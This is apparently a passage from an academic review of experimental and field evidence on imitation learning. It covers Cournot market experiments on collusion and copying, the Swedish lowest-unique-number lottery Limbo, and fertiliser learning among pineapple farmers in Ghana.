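In these experiments, publishing each firm's output and profit made markets more competitive. This complicates competition policy, since regulators often let trade associations publish only industry totals because firms that can watch one another closely may find it easier to collude.

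### Copying a rival or copying a counterpart

A player can copy her opponents, or people in her position who face different opponents. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003), in *Imitation*, found that whom players copy matters more than the exact copying rule.

In the experiment, 162 students played for 60 rounds in populations of nine. Each population had three X-players, three Y-players and three Z-players. In every round, it split at random into three markets with one player of each kind. Players chose one of five actions, labelled *a* to *e*, which stood for outputs of 20, 23, 30, 36 and 40. They did not know what the labels stood for and had not seen the payoffs. The cartel action was *a*, the Cournot action *c* and the competitive action *e*.

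Suppose everybody plays *c* and earns 900, and one X-player tries *e*. The price falls, so she earns 800 and her two rivals earn 600 each. Rivals who can see her result will copy her, because she did better than they did. Other X-players who see it won't, because they earned 900 with *c* in their own markets. Apesteguia and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of copying rules and rare mistakes, players who see only their rivals end up at the competitive outcome, and players who see only their counterparts end up at the Cournot outcome. If they see both, the stable outcomes range from Cournot to higher outputs, and how much higher depends on the rule.

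They also simulated players who followed imitate-the-best in 80 per cent of rounds and chose at random in the rest. The table compares average output per player in the simulations and the experiment.

| Players saw the results of | Simulated imitators | Students | Students, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their rivals | 37.7 | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| Both | 33.6 | 31.7 | 32.3 |
| Their counterparts | 30.3 | 30.3 | 30.7 |

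The order is as predicted, and the differences are statistically significant. But the students did other things besides copying. Those who saw their rivals moved only about a third of the way from the Cournot output to the competitive one, while the simulated imitators moved more than three quarters of the way.

### After a thousand rounds

These experiments lasted 40 or 60 rounds. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) ran a much longer one in *From Imitation to Collusion*, where 72 students played 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in markets of two or three firms. Students saw every firm's output and profit on a graph and knew almost nothing else about the market. After every 400 rounds, they moved to a new group.

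For the first 50 rounds, the markets behaved like those in earlier studies, and output rose close to the competitive level. Output then fell past the Cournot level, and the two-firm markets ended up close to the cartel output.

#### Why output fell

Friedman and colleagues estimated that in the first 50 rounds of the two-firm markets, students moved about 59 per cent of the way towards the highest output in the market and otherwise hardly responded to their rival's output. In the last 50 rounds, they moved only 10 per cent of the way towards the highest output, but 32 per cent of the way towards their rival's output, whether it was higher or lower than their own. The same change occurred in the three-firm markets.

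The two rules differ in how they respond to a cut in output. An imitator who copies the most profitable firm follows a rival who raises output but not one who cuts it, while someone who matches her rival follows in both cases.

In the two-firm market, each firm earns 69 if both produce the minimum of 0.1 units. If one firm raises its output to 1 for a single round, it earns 109 and its rival earns 20. If the rival matches this output in the next round while the first firm returns to 0.1, the first firm earns 20, for a total of 129 over the two rounds instead of 138. If the first firm stays at 1, both earn 60 a round. Matching therefore makes raising output unprofitable, and lets a firm that cuts its output lead the other back to higher profits.

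Students also used a trial-and-error rule: they kept changing output in the same direction if their last change had raised their profit, and reversed direction if it had lowered it. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1998), in *Through Trial & Error to Collusion*, proved that firms using such a rule reach a collusive outcome without knowing anything about the market. When all firms happen to cut output together, all their profits rise, so they all cut again. Matching helps because it keeps the firms moving together.

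The students didn't learn to best-respond. In a paid quiz after some sessions, Friedman and colleagues asked 24 of them whether a firm would gain by producing more than the Cournot output when its rivals produced exactly that. All 24 wrongly thought it would. Nearly all of them knew that a firm could gain for one round by breaking a cartel, but the students still learned to cooperate for longer. In the two-firm markets, the average spell of collusion grew from 24 rounds in the first 400-round block to 174 in the last.

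The number of rounds mattered more than students' thinking time. Output reached about the same level after fifty rounds in this experiment and in earlier studies, although the rounds took about three minutes here and more than an hour in the earlier studies.

#### Markets of four

In Friedman and colleagues' market, the cartel and competitive outputs were the lowest and highest that a firm could choose, which might have made them easier to find. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth (2015), in a comment also titled *From Imitation to Collusion*, repeated the experiment with the more usual market of Huck and colleagues, where both outputs lie well inside the permitted range. They ran six markets with two firms and six with four, and each group stayed together for all 1,200 rounds. The table shows median output per firm for the first study and mean output per firm for the second.

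| Market | Cartel | Cournot | Competitive | Rounds 1–50 | Rounds 801–1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues, two firms | 0.1 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Friedman and colleagues, three firms | 0.1 | 2.7 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, two firms | 24.8 | 33 | 49.5 | 37.2 | 29.3 |
| Oechssler and colleagues, four firms | 12.4 | 19.8 | 24.8 | 29.1 | 22.2 |

Collusion returned in the two-firm markets, but only three of the six stayed at the cartel output, and the others settled near the Cournot output. With four firms, output fell for about 600 rounds and then stopped falling. No four-firm market became permanently collusive, and three stayed close to the competitive output.

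Matching probably becomes less effective as groups grow. If one of two firms raises its output by 3 units, a rival that matches it also adds 3. If one of four firms does so and the others match the average of their rivals, each adds only 1. In a market with a thousand firms, each would add 0.003, which is too little to deter anyone. Six markets of each size is a small sample, but the results suggest that only small groups turn towards collusion, and that large groups would not do so even after long play.

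### People against programmed opponents

Some people also try to influence what others will do. In a large internet experiment by Duersch, Kolb and colleagues, *Rage against the machines* (2010), people played two-firm Cournot markets against a computer. Without telling the players, the researchers programmed the computer to follow one of five rules: best respond to the last round, best respond to the whole history of play, imitate the best, repeat what had paid well before, or use trial and error.

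People often tried to teach the program they played against, giving up some profit at first to steer it towards an action that suited them. On average, they easily beat every program except imitate-the-best.

In the two-firm market of Oechssler and colleagues, each firm produces 33 and earns 1,089 at the Cournot outcome. If a person keeps producing 49.5 against a program that best-responds, the program cuts its output to 24.75. The person then earns about 1,225 and the program about 613. If the program instead follows imitate-the-best, the person has an advantage for only one round. The program then copies her output, the price falls to cost, and both earn nothing.

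This result fits the theorem that an opponent cannot keep increasing her lead over an imitator in such a market. It shows that people can spot and exploit a predictable opponent, but not that they imitate. This makes every experiment with small, fixed groups harder to interpret, because a student who raises her output might be copying a successful rival or trying to push that rival into producing less.

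### How many people imitate

Most models simply assume a share of imitators. The Cournot experiments suggest that only a minority of people imitate consistently.

Huck and colleagues analysed each student separately. Of the 24 who had both market data and rivals' profits, 16 moved towards their best response, 11 towards the average output and six towards the most profitable firm's output. A student could respond to more than one of these targets, but only one of the six did, so five of the 24 looked like pure imitators of the most successful firm. Hardly anybody followed any of the rules exactly. In the version without market data, where copying was easier than calculating, nine of 20 students moved towards the most profitable firm's output.

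Apesteguia and colleagues counted how often each student's choices matched the imitate-the-best rule. About 10 per cent of students matched it in more than 80 per cent of rounds, and more than a third did in over 60 per cent. Across all students, the rate was between 48 and 59 per cent, depending on whose results they saw. Random choices would have matched it 35 per cent of the time.

They also asked the students how they had made their decisions, and sorted the answers.

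| How students described their choices | Answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 41 |
| By what had paid them well before | 33 |
| By copying successful players | 31 |
| By doing something different from others | 12 |
| By working out how the game's payoffs were structured | 10 |
| By looking for a pattern | 8 |

Just under a quarter of the classified answers described copying. Ten students had worked out the structure of the game and knew that everybody would do best if all chose *a*. Apesteguia and colleagues print the answer of one of these students, who complained that the others liked to play *e*.

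These figures measure slightly different things, but they all suggest that between a tenth and a quarter of the students were committed imitators, while a larger group copied some of the time. They come from only two studies, both of students in markets with very few firms. The share also depends on the situation, since people copied more when they lacked market data and when they could see their direct rivals. Apesteguia and colleagues had expected no such preference for copying rivals, and suggest that people may be especially keen to copy someone who is beating them.

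#### When people copy, and when they explore

The students' copying resembled proportional imitation in one respect. Among students who changed their action, those who had fallen further behind the best result they saw were more likely to switch to the action that had produced it. According to the estimates for students who saw their rivals, when the best result was 800, a typical student who had earned 600 and changed her action switched to the best one about 20 per cent of the time. If she had earned 200, she did so about half the time.

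By the same estimates, a student who earned 800 and saw nobody do better still changed her action about 43 per cent of the time. Between 27 and 42 per cent of all choices were actions that neither the student nor anyone she observed had used in the last round. In some of these cases the student was probably returning to an action that had paid well earlier, but many must have been experiments.

Predictions that rely on mistakes being rare are less reliable if a quarter of choices depart from the copying rule. Several players will then often depart at once, so an outcome that takes two simultaneous mistakes to upset is not much more stable than one that takes a single mistake. Apesteguia and colleagues' simulations, which included 20 per cent random choices, are therefore a better guide to their experiment than the theorem.

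Players also explored a lot in experiments outside Cournot markets. In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Arne Traulsen and colleagues had people play a Prisoner's Dilemma with their neighbours on a virtual grid. Players changed their strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume.

#### Copying success or copying behaviour

Lucas Molleman, Pieter van den Berg and Franz Weissing reported in 2014, in *Consistent individual differences in human social learning strategies*, that when people learn from their peers, some look at how much their peers earn and others look only at what their peers do. Each person tended to use the same approach across different games.

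The same researchers showed in 2015 that this affects what a group achieves. In *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, they first sorted people by the kind of information they used and then had each kind play a social dilemma among themselves. Groups that looked at what the majority did cooperated considerably more than groups that looked at success. In a social dilemma, a player who contributes nothing earns more than the contributors in her own group, so anybody who copies success learns to stop contributing. Someone who copies the majority will carry on contributing as long as most others do. (She is an imitator, not a conformist in the sense of the earlier sections.)

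Other researchers doubt that payoffs matter at all in such games. In 2014 Jelena Grujić and colleagues, including Traulsen, compared three grid experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma. They found no significant evidence that players copied the neighbour with the highest payoff or compared payoffs with a neighbour. All three experiments fitted a rule in which a player's chance of cooperating depends on how many neighbours cooperated in the previous round and whether the player did too.

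Results from the Cournot markets and the grids may differ because of what players already know. Someone who has the payoff table of a Prisoner's Dilemma learns little from seeing a neighbour do well by defecting, while a student who doesn't know how a market works has few clues besides other firms' success. Huck and colleagues estimated that the pull towards the most profitable firm was about four times as strong without market data as with it, which is consistent with this explanation.

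### Rules that look like imitation

Experimenters observe what people choose but not why. Several decision rules can lead to the same choice, so a statistical model that omits the rule a person used may misclassify the choice as copying.

Friedman and colleagues tested this by writing programs that followed a known rule in 95 per cent of rounds and chose at random in the rest. They then analysed the programs' choices as if they came from students. When they included best response as a possible explanation, the analysis correctly identified the programs that best-responded. When they left it out, the estimates showed these programs in three-firm markets moving 51 per cent of the way towards the highest output and 19 per cent towards the average, although the programs had copied nobody.

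Their analysis of the students leaves out best response, so the result could have undermined their account of the early rounds. They justify the omission with evidence that the students' outputs were rarely close to a best response at any stage, and that the quiz showed the students didn't know what the best response was.

In the experiment of Huck and colleagues, students changed their outputs more after rounds in which the firms had produced very different amounts. Low producers copying high ones could explain this, but it also happened when students saw only their own profit and had nobody to copy. Huck and colleagues think this happened because outputs tend to be equal when a market is near equilibrium, where nobody gains much by changing.

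Counting choices that match a copying rule can also overstate copying. With five possible actions, a student who sees all five in use will choose one she has seen even if she isn't copying. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore gave less weight to choices made after a student had seen many different actions, which lowered the measured share of copying by one to four percentage points.

Experiments can avoid much of this problem by varying the feedback. When two sets of students face the same market and only one set can see rivals' profits, a difference in output must come from that information. Such a difference is stronger evidence that copying matters than any estimate of one student's rule, but it doesn't show how many students copied.

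### From four players to a crowd

The Cournot and competitive outputs nearly coincide when there are many firms, so the experiments need small groups to tell imitators from optimisers. For the same reason, their outcomes don't carry over directly to large games.

In a small market, a firm can earn more than its rivals by hurting them more than itself. One driver among a thousand can't gain an advantage this way, so if she arrives earlier than the drivers on the other road, it is because her road is faster. Copying a successful person in a crowd is therefore more like copying a counterpart in another market than copying a direct rival. In the experiment of Apesteguia and colleagues, students who could see only their counterparts stayed close to the Cournot outcome, which is the Nash equilibrium of that game.

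The experimental populations had only nine members, however, and each student saw two others. Everyone also faced the same conditions, so a successful counterpart had the same problem to solve, which is often not true in a crowd.

Individual behavior may carry over to large games better than group outcomes do. Students copied more when they knew less about the market, and people in large crowds often know very little about how payoffs arise. The students also explored often, which would keep a large population from getting stuck when an action falls out of use.

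## Field data on imitation in large groups

In field data, it is hard to tell copying from a common cause. *Learning About a New Technology* (Conley and Udry, 2008) gives a well-known example. In the 1950s, the sociologist James Coleman and his colleagues linked doctors' adoption of a new antibiotic to their social ties with other doctors. Van den Bulte and Lilien later argued that this contagion disappears after controlling for marketing. Doctors who knew each other may have been responding to the same sales pitch instead of copying one another.

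Researchers can reduce the problem by studying a crowd whose conditions stay the same, as a Swedish lottery made possible, or by finding out who learned what from whom and when, as Conley and Udry did.

### The lowest unique number wins

On 29 January 2007, Sweden's state-owned gambling company, Svenska Spel, launched a daily game called Limbo. Players paid 10 kronor, about one euro, to bet on a whole number from 1 to 99,999. The player who bet on the lowest number chosen by only one person won at least 100,000 kronor, and bets on a few numbers close to it won small prizes. Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2018), in *Learning by Similarity-weighted Imitation in Winner-takes-all Games*, studied the first 49 days, when players placed an average of 53,783 bets a day. Each player could bet on up to six numbers, so there were between 9,000 and 54,000 players a day.

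Players want to pick a low number that nobody else picks. With three players and the numbers 1 to 3, the symmetric equilibrium is for each player to choose 1 about 46 per cent of the time and 2 and 3 about 27 per cent each. Every number then gives a player a 0.29 probability of winning, so nobody gains by choosing differently.

Östling, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Testing Game Theory in the Field*, derived the equilibrium for a large game in which the number of players varies at random around an average *n*. If a share *p*ₖ of players choose number *k*, a bet on *k* wins with probability

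e^(−*np*ₖ) × (1 − *np*₁e^(−*np*₁)) × … × (1 − *np*ₖ₋₁e^(−*np*ₖ₋₁)).

The first factor is the chance that nobody else picks *k*. Each other factor is the chance that a particular lower number does not have exactly one bet. In equilibrium, the product is the same for every number. With 53,783 bets, the equilibrium has about 11 bets on each of the lowest numbers, slightly fewer on higher ones and almost none above 5,500. Hardly any player could have calculated this, so the game is a good test of learning.

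| | Average number chosen | Median number chosen | Average winning number | Overlap with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4,512 | 1,203 | 1,159 | 45% |
| Week 2 | 2,963 | 1,552 | 1,906 | 59% |
| Week 4 | 2,294 | 1,604 | 1,818 | 65% |
| Week 7 | 2,484 | 1,936 | 1,982 | 73% |
| Equilibrium | 2,595 | 2,542 | 2,595 | 87% |

The last column measures how much the actual distribution of bets overlaps with the predicted one. Players who followed the equilibrium exactly would produce an overlap of only about 87 per cent, because their random choices would not match the prediction perfectly. Much of the movement came in the first two weeks. In the seventh week, players still chose numbers between about 1900 and 2000 too often, apparently because they were thinking of years, and Östling and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that play had reached equilibrium.

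In a similar game, the lowest unique bid auction, the lowest bid that nobody else has made wins the item. *Equilibrium strategy and population-size effects in lowest unique bid auctions* (2011) reports that bids in the smaller auctions were also close to equilibrium, although bidders favoured odd numbers and "original" ones such as 17. The data do not show how the bidders learned.

### Copying numbers close to the winner

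Svenska Spel announced each winning number on television, on its website and on posters in its outlets. The winning number on the first day was 280. If everyone had followed imitate-the-best, they would all have bet on 280 the next day, and no one would have chosen a unique number. Mohlin and colleagues propose a less extreme rule.

1. Every number starts with a weight equal to its share of the first day's bets, so the weights add up to one.
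2. After each draw, players share out one more unit of weight among the winning number and its neighbours. The winner gets the most, and the amount falls in a straight line to zero at a distance *W*, the size of the window.
3. A player chooses each number with a probability equal to its share of the total weight.

If *W* is 3 and the winning number is 10, for example, 10 gets a third of the new unit of weight, 9 and 11 get two ninths each, and 8 and 12 get one ninth each. Old winners keep their weight, so play moves in smaller and smaller steps. The first winner and its neighbours receive half of the total weight at that point, but the winner on day 48 and its neighbours receive only about 2 per cent.

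This rule can lead to equilibrium because crowding corrects itself. When too many people bet on some numbers, those numbers rarely have exactly one bet, so they win less often than their share of the bets would suggest. They then gain little weight, and players move to other numbers. In equilibrium, each number's share of the bets equals its share of the wins, so the weights tend to stay the same.

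Mohlin and colleagues analysed a version in which players add weight only to the winning number, not to its neighbours. In the long run, the shares follow the replicator equation, but *n* times as fast, because every player sees the winner instead of one random player. They proved that if this process settles at a single point, that point is the equilibrium, apart from a distortion that they can make as small as they like. The proof does not rule out endless cycles, but in simulations with 99 numbers and about 27 players, the process was very close to equilibrium after ten million rounds, on average across a hundred starting points.

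Copying neighbouring numbers affects how fast play converges, but not whether it does. In 49 days, players who copied only exact winners would add weight to at most 49 of the 99,999 numbers, and their bets would pile up on those. A small drawback of spreading the weight is that the equilibrium is no longer exactly a rest point. In the simulations, play settled very close to it when *W* was 3 and somewhat further away when *W* was 6.

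### Testing the rule against its rivals

A window of 1,999 fit the lottery data best, though one of 1,000 fit almost as well. The sum of squared differences between predicted and actual shares was 0.0044, compared with 0.0107 for the equilibrium. Part of this advantage comes from starting the rule with players' actual choices on the first day. If it starts with equal weights on all numbers, the error is 0.0083.

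Mohlin and colleagues also considered players who learn in other ways.

- Players who repeat only what has paid them well before would learn far too slowly, since the game had just one main winner a day.
- Players could best-respond to the full record of past bets. This rule's error was 0.0075, and it predicted that numbers would rise faster than they did. Svenska Spel published the record only as raw text files, so few players probably used it.
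- Players could best-respond to the previous day's bets. But on 43 of the 49 days, every number below the winner already had at least one bet, so an extra player could not have won with any number.

The rule's fit to the data is weak evidence on its own, because Mohlin and colleagues designed it after seeing them. Östling and colleagues' laboratory version of the game is a cleaner test. Participants chose a number from 1 to 99 in each of 49 rounds, with about 27 active players per round and a prize of 7 dollars. After each round, they learned only the winning number and their own earnings, so they could not respond to the full distribution of choices.

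Participants' average choice fell from 8.6 in the first seven rounds to 5.2, the equilibrium average, in the next seven. When the winning number rose by one, the average choice rose by about 0.15 in the following round. Over all 49 rounds, the imitation rule fitted no better than the equilibrium (an error of 8.76 against 8.79), because participants had little left to learn after the early rounds. In the first seven rounds, the rule's error was 1.19 against the equilibrium's 1.52, but the rule started from participants' actual first choices. When it started from the equilibrium instead, its error was 1.45.

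People can also seem to copy a winning number when they do not. A winning number has only one bet, fewer than a popular number usually gets, so it will probably attract more bets next time even if nobody pays attention to the result. Mohlin and colleagues therefore simulated players who always followed the equilibrium and compared them with the real participants. The participants moved towards numbers close to the winner, but it remained unclear how much they copied the winner itself.

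#### Three other games

In 2014, Mohlin and colleagues tested the unchanged rule on students in Taiwan, who played 20 rounds each of three new games in groups of about 30. In one game, the second-lowest unique number won. In another, the unique number closest to 50 won. In the third, the number closest to 5 plus 0.3 times the median choice won, so in equilibrium everyone would choose 7. The table shows each rule's error over 20 rounds, with the original game in the first row.

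| Winning number | Copying with *W* = 5 | Copying the exact winner | Repeating one's own successes | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest unique | 4.08 | 12.99 | 6.90 | 4.37 |
| Second-lowest unique | 2.74 | 8.07 | 5.25 | – |
| Unique, closest to 50 | 2.57 | 8.03 | 4.23 | 2.96 |
| Closest to 5 + 0.3 × median | 31.16 | 5.54 | 28.41 | 9.23 |

The window of 5 came from the original game and also worked well in the two other games that reward being unique. It failed in the last game, where 95 per cent of the students were choosing 7 by the tenth round and a rule that spreads bets over neighbouring numbers predicted choices that nobody made. In the closest-to-50 game, students' choices followed the winner's distance from 50 rather than its numerical value, so 49 counted as similar to 52.

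### Can anyone exploit these imitators?

In *Learning by Imitation in Games*, an earlier version of the study, Mohlin, Östling and Wang (2015) note that the lottery is similar in structure to rock-paper-scissors, in which optimisers can beat a crowd of imitators every round. They argue that a population of imitators is nevertheless very hard to exploit in the lottery because it has so many strategies and payoffs.

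Imitators who follow this rule spread their bets over thousands of numbers. An optimiser who knows the rule can predict roughly how many bets will fall in each range. But to win, she has to guess a number that nobody else bets on, and no lower number can have exactly one bet. Near equilibrium, a bet wins about once in 54,000 tries, so a 100,000-kronor prize is worth less than 2 kronor per bet. Even if she knows that the others copy, she probably would not recover her 10-kronor stake on average.

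An organised group could do better. According to The Local's *Game stopped after cheat allegations*, Svenska Spel closed the game after a newspaper reported that players were working together to guarantee themselves up to 90,000 kronor at a time. The article does not describe their method, but the rules allow an obvious one. Suppose 1,000 people placed six bets each and covered every number from 1 to 6,000. They would duplicate any outsider's unique bet in that range and win with the lowest number that no outsider had chosen. They would pay 60,000 kronor for a prize of at least 100,000. This works just as well against players who calculate, so the closure isn't evidence that imitators are especially easy to exploit.

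### Pineapple growers in Ghana

The lottery's conditions were the same every day, which is rare. On a farm, the best choice depends on rain, pests and soil, which affect neighbours at about the same time. Conley and Udry studied three villages in southern Ghana where pineapple was a new crop. The share of farmers growing it rose from under 10 per cent in 1990 to over 46 per cent in 1997. The growers were unsure how much fertiliser to use.

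Suppose a farmer uses more fertiliser after the rains improve, and does well. A few weeks later, her neighbour also uses more. He may have copied her, or he may also have been responding to the rain. Conley and Udry took several steps to separate these explanations.

First, Conley and Udry asked farmers whom they had gone to for advice, instead of assuming that people learn from whoever lives closest. Some of these links joined farmers whose plots were far apart. Second, they used the timing of harvests. Farmers in these villages plant pineapple all year round, so one farmer's harvest often falls between two plantings by another. If the harvest brought a higher profit than similar plots nearby, they counted it as good news about the amount of fertiliser used. They then checked whether the second farmer moved towards that amount at his next planting. Third, they controlled for what other farmers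 within a kilometre had recently used, since those farmers faced much the same weather, weeds and pests.

The data include 107 changes in fertiliser use by 47 farmers. Farmers moved towards amounts that had done surprisingly well for the people they asked. A one-standard-deviation difference in the news they received was associated with a change of about 4 cedis of fertiliser per plant, twice the average amount in use. Only farmers who had recently started growing pineapple responded to this news. They learned mainly from experienced growers and from people about as wealthy as themselves.

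Conley and Udry then repeated the analysis on maize and cassava, which farmers there had grown together for decades and already knew how to grow. Farmers did not adjust their labour to the results of the people they asked for advice. But when Conley and Udry used geographical neighbours in place of advisers, they found a strong and statistically significant "learning" effect. This effect came entirely from shared growing conditions, which researchers with only location data would have mistaken for copying.

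The sample is small and includes only people who had already chosen to grow pineapple, who may be unusually willing to learn from others. Because farmers choose their own advisers, Conley and Udry repeated the test with links predicted from characteristics such as clan and age, and newcomers still responded. However, they report that Duflo, Kremer and Robinson gave information about fertiliser to randomly chosen farmers in western Kenya, which removes most of the problem of common causes, and found that what neighbours knew played very little part in farmers' decisions.

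Even where farmers learn from each other, they may not be imitators. In Conley and Udry's model, farmers are optimisers who treat a neighbour's harvest as evidence about what fertiliser does and then choose the most profitable amount. An imitator who copied surprising successes would often make the same choice. Some farmers responded to lucky results as well as to good choices. About a quarter of them used more fertiliser after seeing it do well, and their profits grew by 122 cedis per plant on average. About as many used less after seeing a low amount do well, and their profits grew by only 62. Conley and Udry believe that the best amount was much higher than most farmers used, so they regard these cuts as mistakes.

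Neither study can show how the share of imitators affects stability. The lottery had a single population of players, and its data are daily totals for each number, including bets that a computer picked at random. Mohlin and colleagues assume that everyone follows the same rule, so they do not estimate how many players copied. In Ghana, newcomers learned from others and veterans did not, but Conley and Udry did not compare villages with different proportions of newcomers. One grower's fertiliser use also has no effect on another's profit, because the growers are too small to change the price of pineapples. A test would need many large groups that play the same game with different shares of imitators.
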